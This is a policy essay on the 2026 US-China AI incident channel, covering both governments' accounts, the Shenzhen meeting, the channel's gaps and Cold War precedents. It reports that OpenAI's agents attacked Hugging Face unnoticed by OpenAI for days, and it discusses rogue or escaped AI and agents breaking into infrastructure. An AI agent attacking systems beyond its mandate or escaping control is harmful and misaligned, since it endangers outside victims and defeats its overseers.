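### Two accounts of the September agreement

Shortly before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump and Xi approved a version in Washington, and each government then published its own account.

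| | Chinese government's account | White House's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | In November | By November |
| Incident channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| Among the other points | The countries can jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI, which must stay under human control | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" |

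The two accounts of the channel match closely. The difference in names would matter only if the American term, "super intelligence", were taken literally. The channel would then have nothing to cover, because nobody has yet built a system far more capable than any human. But the White House uses the term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel.

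The Chinese phrase "misuse and abuse" doesn't cover a loss of control. The words about human control come closer, but they don't commit either government to do anything about its laboratories.

Lonergan points out that the agreement includes no way to enforce or verify it and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other and so makes an accidental conflict less likely. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

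### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue would protect both countries from shared risks, and that each would promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the Azerbaijani news agency Report gives much the same account from the official text of the speech.

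The offer to compare tests goes further than the channel, because it could make Chinese models safer before anything went wrong. The offer resembles Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel. In the same speech, Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Six days later, the Trump administration announced new limits on China's access to American AI chips. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met for an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Beijing's account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but didn't mention the chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had still agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, and its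 scope was unclear.

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two statements may be compatible, since Trump could object to rules made by international bodies but accept a bargain between two leaders. He said the guardrails would come from "the two of us".

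Bessent said the same day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also seem to have left tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce for that meeting, so AI may not get much attention.

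### What the incident channel is meant to do

Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a proposed hotline that a government could use to warn of a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or to explain that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack.

Only the warnings about rogue AI depend on the shared-vulnerability argument. A government that thought runaway AI was a minor nuisance could still want to prevent a war over a misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued for explanations in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.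 He called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

An explanation helps only if the other side believes it, and timing probably matters a great deal. Suppose that before any message arrives, the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Let $a$ be the chance that a government sends the message after an accident, and $d$ the chance that it sends the same message after a deliberate attack. When the message arrives, the chance that the event was an accident becomes

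$$\frac{a}{a + d}$$

Once the victim has noticed the attack and accused the other government, almost any government would call it an accident. If a government would say so 95 percent of the time after a real accident ($a = 0.95$) and 90 percent of the time after a deliberate attack ($d = 0.9$), its claim raises the chance that the attack was an accident only from 50 to 51 percent. An attacker would rarely give itself away before the victim had noticed anything. If $a = 0.6$ and $d = 0.05$ for a message sent that early, the chance rises to 92 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a late explanation may be very weak evidence of an accident.

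### What the channel lacks

The two governments have not published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, would include unexpected behaviour by frontier models, major AI-enabled cyber events and large failures in critical infrastructure.

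The choice of definition is difficult because AI causes many kinds of trouble. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relays an analysis from the American magazine *The National Interest* about an AI-assisted intelligence report that misidentified a Chinese ship on 26 September, just after Xi's visit. The report claimed that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it before senior officials learned of the error. The error might have led to a confrontation, but a definition limited to runaway systems would leave it out because nobody had lost control of an AI.

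American and Soviet negotiators faced a simpler version of this problem in 1971, when their governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials could usually tell whether an event met that description, but it is much harder to tell when an AI agent that has got into a foreign server has caused a serious incident.

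The channel also needs people at each end who will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, partly because most experts on frontier AI work in companies and universities while governments make the decisions. An American duty officer would need to understand a company's report well enough to explain it to Beijing.

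The most serious gap is in what governments know. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers exchange standard messages around the clock about arms-control agreements. Those messages concern the governments' own actions, whereas private companies control frontier AI in the United States. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company hasn't reported, and no federal rule specifically requires a report. Al-Sayed considers such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

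OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington about the attack in those four days, American officials might have honestly replied that they knew of no American involvement. Beijing would have learned a few days later that an American company's agents were responsible, which could have made Washington's next message harder to believe.

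### Helping a rival to be safe

The Cold War gives some reason to think that a simple channel can be useful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The following June, the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow.

Washington and Moscow used the hotline for a purpose much like LaRoche's during the Six-Day War in June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were in the air, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. Johnson could do this because his navy had launched the aircraft and told Washington about it, but a president might know nothing about an American company's AI agent until it had already broken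 into a computer system.

The United States also tried to help the Soviet Union prevent accidents. Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the correct code. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American precautions publicly at a conference in Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviets would adopt similar measures. It is unclear how much this influenced Soviet designs.

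Sharing the idea of the lock could help Moscow keep a firmer grip on its weapons, but American officials thought a Soviet weapon that could be fired without permission was worse than one that only Soviet leaders could fire. An American who helped Chinese laboratories control their AI would have to make a similar judgement, because a more controllable system would also serve the Chinese government better. That judgement is harder to accept for someone like Senator Cruz, who mainly fears AI that does what Beijing wants.

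The comparison is also weak because a lock adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, whereas methods of controlling AI may be commercially valuable, since customers will pay for an AI that follows instructions reliably. The Clinton administration reportedly declined to share even lock technology with China in the 1990s, partly because it might reveal too much about American warheads. Methods for testing whether a model can escape might be easier to share, since a laboratory can describe a test without revealing how it built the model.

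### Reasons for distrust

Senior American officials doubt that they could verify or enforce an agreement on AI, and Trump's advisers disagree about whether to negotiate with China. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, expects a disaster to push Trump and Xi towards a deal. But he says in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that no existing technology could confirm that China had stopped. He also rules out a treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it.

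These are good objections to a slowdown that relies on promises. They are weaker objections to the incident channel, which needs no ratification and does not require either side to stop anything. The channel also has a verification problem, because when one government is silent, the other cannot tell whether it has had no incidents or is hiding one.

Beijing suspects that talk of danger is a way to hold China back. During the American debate over safety in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". According to Tom's Hardware, China has also suggested that a slowdown could hamper its developers. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's essay that month called for both a slowdown and a lasting American lead.

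Each government has given the other more reasons for distrust. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the summer, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry complained of "AI hegemonism". China's national vulnerability database claimed that Anthropic's Claude contained a back door, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before their talks. Washington announced the November chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

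Those limits were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People who think Chinese laboratories are dangerously careless might support the limits, which could also leave an escaped system with fewer places to run. But the administration justifies its chip controls mainly on the grounds that the chips would strengthen China's military and AI capabilities. Bessent said on 20 November that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, which is a worry about misuse rather than loss of control.

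### Which claim does each government act on?

The American government's conduct is consistent with the claim that an AI system escaping control abroad could harm Americans. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a channel for warnings about other countries' models, which would make little sense if accidents with those models could not harm people elsewhere. But Trump has called AI dangers a hoax, so his government may hold even this weak claim less firmly than Bessent does.

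Washington doesn't act as though a loss of control would be equally dangerous in any country. It describes Chinese models as a threat and American leadership as protection, and it has left its own companies' safety largely to voluntary promises. Bessent's offer to compare tests gives slightly more support to the claim that American safety depends on Chinese laboratories, since Americans gain from safer Chinese models only if Chinese failures can hurt them. But a government that thought this dependence was heavy would probably do more than offer to compare tests.

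China's conduct also fits the reach claim, with the danger running from the United States to China. Chen has described American models as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, and Chan says that Beijing is watching incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face very closely. Chinese diplomats argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances, so they don't treat the two countries' laboratories as equally dangerous either.

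If Chinese leaders believed that their safety depended on American laboratories, they would probably press hard for limits on them. Xiao writes that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks. China also seems wary of a slowdown that would bind its own companies. Its domestic rules suggest that it thinks safety at home is worthwhile whatever Americans do, as Sheehan recommends. That policy is sensible, but it isn't evidence that Beijing thinks its safety depends on Washington.

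Chan's explanations for the talks have little to do with a shared danger. He thinks Trump feels free to talk because Trump believes America is ahead, and that China has become more willing as it appears to fall behind. Either government could lose interest if the gap between them changed.

However, governments' actions are an imperfect guide to what they believe. An official who believed the danger was shared might still refuse an agreement that nobody could verify, and might have to begin with something as modest as a hotline. The American and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963 but didn't promise to report nuclear accidents to each other until 1971.
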